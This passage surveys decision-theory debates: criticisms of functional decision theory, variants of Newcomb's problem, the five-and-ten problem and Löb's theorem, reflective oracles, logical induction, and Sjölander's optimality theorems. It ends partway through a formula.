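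### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail the agent again. FDT recommends refusing, as it does in the case of mechanical blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane because the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer prevent that.

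One reader objected that FDT would pay such a small sum if the blackmailer were fallible enough. Schwarz replied that his argument against FDT needs only some level of reliability at which FDT refuses to pay, and such a level clearly exists. He also conceded that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The blackmail case therefore adds little to Bomb, except a smaller demand and a more ordinary threat.

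In Procreation, another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, so FDT seems to recommend that he have them.

Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, life as a parent 10, and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that FDT's recommendation determined whether his father had him. If FDT recommended against having children, his expected utility would be 100 × (1 − p). If it recommended having them, his utility would be 10. FDT therefore recommends having children if p is above 90%. CDT recommends against it, since he already exists and his choice cannot change that.

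A reader replied that the father cannot have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on FDT in the same way, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man only needs some reason to believe their choices were the same. Another reader thought the comparison was unfair to FDT, since refusing to have children leads to a good life for a follower of CDT but no life for a follower of FDT. This resembles the problem with a copy of Fiona. A son who follows CDT benefits from his father's having followed FDT, but is free to choose differently himself. Whether his better life counts against FDT depends on which problems are fair, a question that *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* did not settle.

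A reader of Schwarz's post offered a version with smaller stakes. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. Later she asks him to return $9, though she cannot make him. As Schwarz reconstructs the story, Alice had worked out before paying that FDT would recommend returning the $9. This amused her, and she would have paid only $10 if FDT had recommended keeping it. An FDT agent in Fred's position compares keeping $11 with keeping $10, so he returns the $9, although the whole $20 is already in his wallet. In this case and in Procreation, the agent accepts a loss because of what FDT recommends in general, even if the other person knew nothing about how he himself would decide.

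Schwarz accepts that agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins may do better over a lifetime, but he would produce such agents by changing what they want. Suppose two twins each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. If one twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, she will compare their combined sentences, which are two or ten years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses, whatever the other does. CDT then recommends silence. Similarly, CDT recommends refusing blackmail to a person proud enough to prefer ruin to paying.

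Schwarz's proposal may explain why cooperation and defiance seem sensible to us, since evolution could have given us these desires. But it doesn't settle what to do in a case that stipulates selfish preferences. One reader also complained that it blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for achieving them. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

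### Predictors who do not model the agent

MacAskill's other objections concern how FDT distinguishes predictions from correlations. A predictor in Newcomb's problem need not model how the agent decides. She might know that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. She might know how the agent has behaved before, or paint the clear box the agent's favourite colour. MacAskill argues that in these cases she is not running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT should recommend taking two boxes. Yet the original reason for taking one box did not seem to depend on how she made her prediction. If he is right, FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of the problem, even though that recommendation was supposed to motivate the theory.

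Many of FDT's defenders accept taking both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality alone. Suppose there are as many Scots as English people, 90% of Scots take one box, and 90% of English people take both. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and nobody else, so she is right 90% of the time.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
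| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average for people making this choice | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are much richer on average, but only because most of them are Scottish. An English person who takes one box gets nothing. As one reader pointed out, EDT may also recommend two boxes here, because an agent who knows her nationality learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice. The example therefore does little to show that FDT recommends two boxes too often. MacAskill would need an agent who does not know her nationality. EDT would then recommend one box and FDT would still recommend two, but EDT's advice is not obviously better.

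His other examples are harder to dismiss, because an agent's past behaviour may reveal a lot about how she makes decisions. Demski agreed that FDT seems to take two boxes more often than we would like. He suggested that even nationality might be connected with the decision in the way that matters to FDT. Perhaps 10% of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. If one of them decided differently, the others might too, which could slightly change what the predictor expects of Scots. Demski thought this effect might be too weak to change her forecast. He thinks a better account of dependence should get such cases right.

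A drawback of FDT is that its advice depends on more than a predictor's track record. Bentham's Bulldog objects that two methods of prediction could always give the same result, yet FDT might recommend taking one box with one method and two with the other. A defender can reply that CDT's advice also depends on more than correlation, since CDT treats a habit that causes a disease differently from one that merely accompanies it. But causal theorists can often use experiments to tell these habits apart, while FDT's supporters have no agreed method for identifying subjunctive dependence.

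### From a lesion to a predictor

FDT treats a prediction differently from a mere correlation, so it ought to be possible to say where one becomes the other. MacAskill imagines a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, that makes people take one box and also causes the opaque box to be full. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that someone sees the lesion, infers that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box for that reason. FDT's supporters would presumably recommend taking one box, although the lesion still explains both the choice and the money. We can also imagine a series of cases in which this person understands less and less of what she is doing, or in which the lesion gradually comes to resemble a predictor. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change somewhere in the series could reverse which choice is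 rational.

One of his readers doubted that FDT treats the second case differently, because a lesion that someone reads off still does not depend on the agent's decision. FDT should therefore recommend two boxes there as well. Readers also replied that every decision theory has sudden switches. For example, if the price of one hotel rises slowly, a traveller will at some point book another. Demski noted that CDT's advice can switch when the agent becomes slightly more confident about what causes what. Suppose there is a probability r that the predictor will fill the opaque box only after watching the agent choose. CDT recommends one box when $1,000,000 × r is greater than $1,000, so its advice switches when r passes 0.1%.

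But at that point the two options are equally good, so it matters little which one the agent takes. MacAskill's series is more troubling if dependence is all or nothing. Just before the switch, two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under FDT. Just after it, with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing would be worth $979,000 more. To avoid this jump, FDT would have to treat dependence as a matter of degree. If deciding on one box instead of two raised the chance of a full box by d, one-boxing would be better when d was above 0.1%, and the difference in value would change gradually along the series. When Yudkowsky and Soares presented the theory, they did not say how to measure d.

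*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the switch and argues that there should be several. In its modified theory, the agent starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes in the world that respond as her own decision process does. She departs from CDT only if she can gain by exploiting the match, and she weights that gain by how likely she thinks the match is to be real.

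| Predictor | Recommendation of pragmatic FDT |
|---|---|
| Uses only the agent's nationality | Two boxes |
| A perceptive person who relies on instinct | Usually two boxes |
| Simulates the agent | One box |
| Simulates an agent who can detect simulations | One box if simulated, two if real |

The agent therefore takes two boxes at both ends of the series. Against a crude predictor, her decision doesn't influence the forecast. If she can detect simulations, she can get the predictor to expect one box and then take two. The argument for taking two boxes is less convincing in the middle of the series. With the usual sums, even a weak link between her decision process and the perceptive person's forecast would justify taking one box if it changed the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. To justify taking two, she has to think that the person's instincts respond to almost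 nothing about how she will choose.

### Do two systems run the same algorithm?

FDT also assumes that there is a fact about which systems compute the same function. MacAskill questions this with an example of two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if the foreign convention is reversed, it computes the same answers and writes them differently. MacAskill thinks the physical facts do not favour either description, so whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols. FDT would then recommend taking one box or two depending on that interpretation.

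A reader replied that the interpretation doesn't matter. If the simulation speaks French and outputs "deux boîtes" when the agent outputs "two boxes", the agent can still work out what follows from each of her choices. Pragmatic FDT turns this reply into a definition. Let f and g be the functions that two systems compute, and let φ be a reversible translation between their inputs and between their outputs. The functions are isomorphic if

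g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ^−1

In other words, we can compute g by translating its input, applying f, and translating the result back. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of each output. The post says that FDT needs only such a translation, and that nobody has to decide whether the calculators "really" run the same algorithm.

MacAskill had anticipated that very many physical processes would match the agent's algorithm if answers of this kind let us choose the translation freely. Some part of the US economy might match it by accident, and an FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision. Pragmatic FDT excludes such matches unless the agent can find and exploit them. It recommends checking a proposed match by ordinary methods, such as comparing computer code, looking for inputs on which the two systems differ, and running randomised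 trials of a predictor.

The definition relies mostly on these checks. Suppose a predictor goes by a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. We can define a translation that pairs having the gene with taking two boxes and lacking it with taking one. The post still recommends taking two boxes, because we have never seen the gene change with the agent's decision. So the agent needs both a translation and evidence about what would change if she decided differently. The definition solves the problem of reversed signs, but it does not specify what such a change would involve when logic already fixes the decision function's output.

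Schwarz thinks we have no good account of what it means to suppose something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes where it actually recommends one, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. We would also need to know whether to hold FDT's recommendations in other problems fixed when we suppose a different one in this problem. Demski thinks work on uncertainty about logic answers part of this objection, but he agrees that it is still very hard to specify the right suppositions. He believes CDT and EDT eventually face the same difficulty.

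Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, since that is at least possible. But it is hard to do this without turning FDT into one of its rivals. Bentham's Bulldog considers an agent who asks how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm takes one box. If the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, learning this would suggest that she has the right gene, so she would take one box. FDT's supporters reject that advice, and he concludes that the proposal turns FDT into updateless EDT. If the agent instead considers only what her disposition causes, she follows the updateless version of CDT described earlier and defects against her twin.

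Pragmatic FDT avoids both results when it can establish a suitable match, but otherwise it follows CDT and has the same problems. For example, if the seller in the two-box sale predicts the buyer's choice from a gene, the buyer cannot exploit any match between his decision and her forecast, so he follows CDT, buys a box, and loses money on average.

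## What goes wrong when a procedure reasons about its own output?

An FDT or UDT agent evaluates an option by supposing that its own decision function returns that option. If the agent is a deterministic program, the function returns only one output for a given input, so every other supposition is logically false. An agent that knows its own program may be able to prove this, and must then work out what would follow from something it knows to be impossible.

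Other theories have a similar difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how any theory would evaluate the options of a deterministic program that has a full description of its deterministic world. EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain it will not perform. CDT evaluates an act by setting its value in a causal graph, so it needs a graph where the act is a single node. An accurate description of a computer would contain transistors, and leaving them out can matter, for instance if some choices take so much computing that the machine overheats. FDT and UDT suppose that the program returns an output it does not in fact return. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so an agent that can prove it will not return B can also prove both that returning B would earn it a million and that it would earn it nothing.

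People seem able to reason about their own choices without choosing badly as a result. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine someone who knows that she will take $10 when offered a choice between $10 and $5. Asked what would happen if she took the $5, she may say something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still expects the $5 to be the worse choice. But a program might have absurd expectations about the $10 and take the $5 because of them.

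### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs. The agent, A, returns 5 or 10, depending on which note it takes. The world, U, pays whatever A returns. Each program can refer to the other's source code. A spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y."

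If A finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If A has enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 note is worth less.

The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems strong enough for arithmetic, which can therefore express statements about what they can prove. Löb's theorem says that such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it also proves P. An article in the review Inference explains why this is surprising. If a system's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so we might expect it to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every sentence P.

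The proof uses a sentence S that says "if S is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, and it can combine the two to prove P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, the system proves that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. That is exactly what S says, so the system has now proved S.
4. The system can therefore prove that S is provable, and P follows.

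Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". Suppose P is provable. Then A's search succeeds and A returns 5. U also returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because A does not return 10, and a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" clause is false. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be carried out within the proof system, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and A finds a proof and takes the $5.

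The proof contains no mistake, but Demski and Garrabrant call it *spurious* because A rejects the $10 after proving that taking it would yield nothing, and A can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Thinking for longer does not help. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas A eventually stops searching, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited time and memory.

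Some readers suspect that the 5/10 problem relies on a trick. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to a version in which the programmer has told the agent to look for one arbitrary sentence, so the agent isn't really comparing its options. Demski and Garrabrant's agent considers several sentences, but they admit they cheated slightly by having it take $5 in response to a proof and $10 by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the two notes pay and take the better note. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that each note pays its face value is very short.

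That protection can fail if U performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof has to follow the calculation, but a spurious one can ignore it and may then be shorter. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), pointed this out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In his main example, the agent gets its proofs from a separate program and acts on them only after checking that they are valid. The program searches only for a proof that the act worth 5 is best. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, because the agent would act on it and so make its conclusion true. The agent confirms that the proof is valid and gives up an act worth 10. Slepnev adds that if the rejected act had been worth 0, the agent would have chosen correctly for the same spurious reason. So an agent's success in a test does not show that it evaluates its options properly.

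### Changing the order of the search

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that searches in a safer order. The agent starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each option, whether there is a proof that the option leads to that outcome. It takes the first option for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome.

In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays $10. If its axioms are sound, it can't find one, because it would then take the $5 and receive only $5, making the proved statement false. It next looks for a proof that taking the $10 pays $10, finds one immediately, and takes the $10.

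Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explained in 2014 why this works. If the agent could prove that it will reject some option, it could also prove that taking the option leads to the best outcome, because a false premise implies anything. It would then take the option, contradicting its own proof. This cannot happen if its axioms are consistent, so the agent never proves that it will reject an option, and therefore never has the false premise that a spurious proof needs.

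The search has no length limit, so no real computer could complete it. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. A more serious drawback is that the agent needs a proof that an option leads to a particular outcome, and there may be no such proof if the outcome depends on chance or on other agents who are searching for proofs about what this one will do. The method can also fail when the agent evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose the program always returns "Low" but would have earned more for "Medium" and most for "High". Because we can prove that it never returns "Medium", we can also prove the conditional "if it returns 'Medium', it gets the best outcome", so the method may recommend "Medium".

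*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* argues against a proposal by Garrabrant for recognising spurious consequences by the length of their proofs. In its example, act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) is consistent, and 0 if it is not. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so no such proof exists and the agent takes act 2.

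However, there is a short proof that act 1 pays nothing. If the agent took act 1, Peano arithmetic would have proved that act 1 pays 10. It could also prove that the agent took act 1, and so prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. But almost everyone believes Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so would say act 1 would have paid 10. The post argues that we should trust this intuition over the short proof.

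### Hiding the program or adding randomness

A simpler repair is to keep A's source code out of the axioms that A uses to evaluate its options. A then can't prove which note it will take, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* notes that this restores a sharp boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, which the problem was designed to remove. The boundary is harmless when the agent is choosing between banknotes, but in Newcomb's problem an agent that ignores its own program can't recognise that the predictor is simulating that program. The simulation is FDT's reason for taking one box.

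Timeless decision theory, FDT's forerunner, lets the agent recognise its program but treats the output as unknown. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains how this works in a causal graph. When two machines carry out the same calculation, like the calculators in Paris and Tokyo, the graph has a "logical node" for the result, with an arrow to each machine, so their answers match. The agent adds a similar node for its own algorithm and evaluates options by setting that node's value. Soares and Fallenstein object that such graphs are hard to build, because the agent would have to find every copy of its algorithm in a description of molecules and also represent opponents who have only an imperfect model of it. The node also represents uncertainty about a calculation, and an agent that has finished the calculation is no longer uncertain about it.

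Another repair is to have the agent occasionally choose at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call *epsilon-exploration*. An agent that departs from its usual choice 1% of the time soon learns what each note pays, and averages $9.95 if it usually takes the $10. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its usual choices. Uncertainty about its own choice isn't enough, because the agent may expect the unusual choice to come with brain damage, as in the cosmic-ray case.

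An agent that explores can still learn the wrong lesson, because an act may have different consequences when it is random than when it is the agent's policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard applying for a job with an interviewer who can read her source code. An interviewer who cannot foresee a random theft, or who forgives it as an anomaly, may hire her anyway, so she learns that stealing benefits her. If she stole as a policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire her.

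Slepnev raised a related problem about copies. Suppose Newcomb's predictor decides whether to fill box B by simulating the agent, and the agent and the simulation each independently depart from their usual choice 1% of the time.

| Agent's usual choice | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it finds that taking two boxes pays $1,000 more. It therefore learns to two-box, as a CDT agent would, and ends up with about $11,000 a game. If the agent and its simulation always explored together, it would learn to take one box. But for that, someone would have to tell the agent where its copies are, which is part of what it was supposed to work out.

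### When a self-fulfilling proof helps

The argument that costs A $5 can also produce cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma (2014)* studies programs that read each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. But if there were a proof that both copies cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable. Critch's version of the theorem extends this kind of cooperation to programs with limited resources.

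A self-fulfilling proof is therefore not always a reason to distrust an agent's reasoning. FairBot's proof that its opponent will cooperate makes that cooperation happen, whereas the proof in the five-and-ten problem makes the agent's estimate of the $10 only vacuously true, because it leads the agent never to take the $10.

### Agent simulates predictor

In a version of Newcomb's problem known as "agent simulates predictor", which forum contributors credit to Gary Drescher, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can reason about the agent only in general terms, while the agent can run the predictor's whole program and learn the forecast before choosing. This reverses the usual setup, in which we imagine that the predictor understands the agent better.

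Whatever forecast the agent finds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. This argument is short enough for the predictor to follow without simulating anything. The predictor therefore leaves out the $1 million, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with less computing power might have taken one box and gotten the $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal models of such a game, one of which has a good outcome. Both use Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The predictor fills the box if and only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first act for which it finds one.

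| Agent searches for proofs in | Predictor searches for proofs in | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to a length limit | Peano arithmetic, without limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, without limit | ZFC, up to a length limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first model, the agent doesn't have time to follow the predictor's search, but its axioms imply that the predictor's conclusions are true. It can therefore prove that the box is full if it takes one box, and it finds no proof that any act pays $1,001,000. In the second model, the agent can follow the predictor's search to the end, but its axioms don't imply that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. Whatever the search yields, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays an extra $1,000.

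A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be right in the second model, because the agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing pays nothing without also proving that it pays $1,000,000.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which an agent does worse because it can predict better. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, the players receive the amounts they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human. The human has heard that UDT predicts very well, so he writes 9 and expects the agent to foresee this. The agent does foresee it and writes 1.

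The agent would do better in both games if it settled on a policy before working out what the other party will do. Under UDT, agents already ignore what they have observed, but the original theory does not count calculations as observations. Demski and Garrabrant list *logical updatelessness*, the extension of UDT to facts an agent learns by reasoning, as an open problem. The agent would need to think long enough to understand its options but stop before it worked out the forecast. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that UDT works only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation, while a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

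### Is this version of Newcomb's problem fair?

Defenders of FDT call a predictor fair if she responds only to what the agent decides. The opening post of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* questions whether the predictor in that problem is fair, because she can forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms. In the formal model, she leaves the box empty whenever she finds no proof either way. An agent that takes one box by a simple rule then gets $1,000,000, while one that does so after a calculation too long for her to follow gets nothing. Both agents take one box, so the payoff depends on how they decided.

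One reply describes three definitions of a fair problem for UDT, based on single-player games, programs with access to a halting oracle (an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop), and formulas about provability. "Agent simulates predictor" fits none of them. Another reply defends the problem by imagining a long series of such games, in which the agent and the predictor both know the results of every earlier game. A predictor that learns from experience will eventually recognise how the agent behaves, however complicated its program is, so only the agent's policy matters and the problem seems fair.

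Both replies seem right about the versions they describe. The repeated game has a fair predictor, but it also gives the agent evidence she lacks in the single game. A third reply is that a problem is fair if it captures something about real life, as this one does about bargaining. By that standard, the agent's loss can be a useful criticism of UDT even if the predictor would be unfair in the other sense.

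### A forecast that the agent can see

The agent in the last problem learned the forecast by calculating it. A predictor might also announce her forecast. She can then be accurate only if the agent, on hearing the forecast, acts as predicted. Whether such a forecast exists depends on how the agent responds to what she announces.

| Agent's rule | Told "one box" | Told "two boxes" | Accurate announcements |
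|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One | One | "One box" |
| Always take both | Two | Two | "Two boxes" |
| Do as predicted | One | Two | Either |
| Defy the prediction | Two | One | Neither |

As with the note in the Bomb case, no predictor can truthfully announce what the defiant agent will do, but she can still predict it accurately if she keeps the forecast to herself. If an agent instead does whatever is announced, the predictor can control its choice by deciding which of two accurate forecasts to announce. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent still chooses its pattern of responses, and can choose one that works to its advantage. A decision problem that includes an announced forecast therefore rules out agents that would defy it, so we cannot use the problem to score a theory whose followers would do so.

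The same conflict arises when two programs try to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two deterministic players with unlimited computing power who know each other's source code. They cannot both predict correctly, because the first would then match the second's choice while the second avoided the first's. If each runs the other's program to find out its choice, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither program halts. A halting oracle does not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

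### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the regress with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can give the oracle another program, M, and a probability, p, and ask whether M returns 1 with a probability above p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
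- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with any probabilities.

A program can ask the oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above 50%, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, at random, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the third rule allows either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle of this kind exists for all such questions.

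An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, and the agent scales these to utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. It constructs a program that returns 1 with probability

(utility of act 1 − utility of act 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.6 − 0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.4

It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes act 0. The method also works when the utilities depend on what other agents with the same oracle will do, because the agent never has to simulate them. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only her own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

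These agents follow CDT, and each starts with a model of what every act would cause. The oracle solves the problem of mutual prediction but not the problem of where that model comes from. In a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, two identical agents of this kind defect, though two FairBots would cooperate. When a game has several equilibria, which one the agents play depends on the oracle.

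*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games (2025)* extends the approach to players who know neither the game nor each other's strategies. It constructs a class of strategies with a "grain of truth", meaning that each player initially gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Some strategies in the class come close to a Nash equilibrium over time. They are also *limit-computable*, so a program can approximate them with a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. This is progress on how agents can learn to predict one another, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem already knows the whole game.

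### Logical induction

Reflective oracles are idealised devices, but in 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, an algorithm that an ordinary computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them as it calculates. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. If a 7 appears in about a tenth of the decimal places of pi, with no pattern that a trader could exploit, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has had time to calculate.

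An agent that reasons in this way can be uncertain about its own output even though logic determines that output, so it can assign a conditional expectation to each option. A predictor that uses logical induction can learn from similar cases how an agent behaves, as in the repeated version of "agent simulates predictor". An agent can also come to trust a predictor whose axioms are stronger than its own because the predictor has a good record.

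But logical induction does not guarantee sensible expectations about the options the agent doesn't choose. As the agent becomes almost certain that it will take the $5, it has less and less evidence about what taking the $10 would pay. It may have to explore to get that evidence, and exploration has the drawbacks described above. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that an agent conditioning on its own output may have the same difficulties as EDT.

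### Does every theory have a verdict to score?

To compare theories by their winnings, we need to know what each recommends. This is fairly easy in Newcomb's problem, because the description specifies how the box's contents are related to the agent's choice. It is harder when the description consists only of programs. In the five-and-ten problem, one way of searching for proofs earns the agent $5, another earns $10, and an agent that usually takes the $10 but explores 1% of the time averages $9.95. UDT's original definition does not specify which of these methods to use, so it does not determine UDT's score.

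An anonymous reader of Slepnev's post argued that his agent doesn't follow UDT, because UDT requires comparing what would happen under different outputs, and a proof that relies on the other outputs being impossible makes no such comparison. This is a reasonable defence of UDT, but nobody has defined that kind of comparison in general. Soares and Fallenstein say that there is no satisfactory theory of what would happen under a different output, and are not sure that one is possible. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct answers about what would have happened, and that agents invent them. They reply that we would still have to explain what intelligent agents do when they choose well.

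The winnings of a particular program are easier to define. Someone outside the problem can insert one program after another and record what each earns. A program that always takes the $10, for example, earns $10. We can therefore rank programs in a fully specified problem without knowing what follows from a logically false supposition. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this observer has already solved most of the problem by dividing the world into an agent and everything else, and that an agent inside the world cannot simply do the same. To rank FDT or UDT in this way, we would first have to know which program the theory selects, which in problems like these depends on how the theory treats logically false suppositions.

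## What has been proved about optimality, and on which assumptions?

A few researchers have defined a performance measure and then proved which procedures do well by it. To do this, they had to specify how a predictor's forecast depends on the agent, which informal arguments often leave vague. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from the different ways they specify this dependence.

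### Making everyone follow one theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, for instance through education. She wants the theory that would make people best off on average, so the measure is

E(U(d)) = the average utility in the population if everyone followed theory d

Sjölander represents the population with a set of equations that show how each variable depends on its causes and on a random term. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms, so agents can differ in their genes, tastes and circumstances. Each agent has a decision theory and a subjective model of the world. He defines three theories:

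- An EDT agent performs the act with the highest average utility among people who perform it.
- A CDT agent performs the act that would have the highest average utility if everyone were made to perform it.
- An agent who follows *personal decision theory* (PDT), which is Sjölander's own proposal, performs the act that would give her the highest utility.

Suppose smoking would raise the utility of 70% of people from 0 to 1 and lower that of the other 30% from 1 to 0. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and the average utility would be 0.7. If everyone followed PDT, only the people who benefit would smoke, and the average would be 1.

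His theorems use two assumptions. *Correct subjective models* means that the followers of each theory are right about the quantities it has them compare. PDT agents, for example, know exactly what each act would give them. *No direct effect* means that a person's theory affects her utility only through the act she chooses. This would fail if, say, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy. Sjölander proves that:

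1. If subjective models are correct, all EDT agents perform the same act, and so do all CDT agents.
2. If there is also no direct effect, CDT scores at least as high as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, including EDT.
3. Under the same two assumptions, PDT scores at least as high as any theory whatsoever.

The proof that PDT is optimal assumes that a theory matters only through the acts it leads to, and that every PDT agent performs the act that is best for her. If both assumptions hold, nobody could gain from following a different theory.

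This makes the result secure but not very informative, since an agent who knows exactly what each act would give her is no longer choosing under uncertainty. Many causal theorists would say that she is following CDT with complete information, because they think CDT uses everything the agent believes about her own case. Sjölander suspects that some authors have meant this all along. The guarantee also fails when people misjudge themselves. If everyone in the smoking example had a 40% chance of being wrong about their group, PDT would average 0.6, less than CDT.

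The assumption of correct models also disadvantages EDT. Under it, EDT agents use averages from the actual population, in which people follow various theories. Once the policy-maker converts everyone to EDT, they all perform the same act, so the correlation they relied on no longer exists.

The theorem does not conflict with Skalse's argument that every theory loses to a rival in some problem, because in the problem built against PDT, no belief about the opaque box would be correct.

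### Newcomb's problem under Sjölander's measure

A predictor might base its forecasts on signs that depend on a person's decision theory, such as eye movements or brain activity. If the policy-maker taught people a different theory, the forecasts would change, and so would the contents of the boxes. A person's theory would then affect her winnings directly as well as through her choice. The theorems in favour of CDT and PDT assume that there is no such direct effect, so they do not apply in this case.

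Sjölander therefore calculates the scores separately. If the small prize is x and the large one is z, theory d scores

E(U(d)) = x × P(agent takes both boxes) + z × (1 − P(predictor foresees both boxes))

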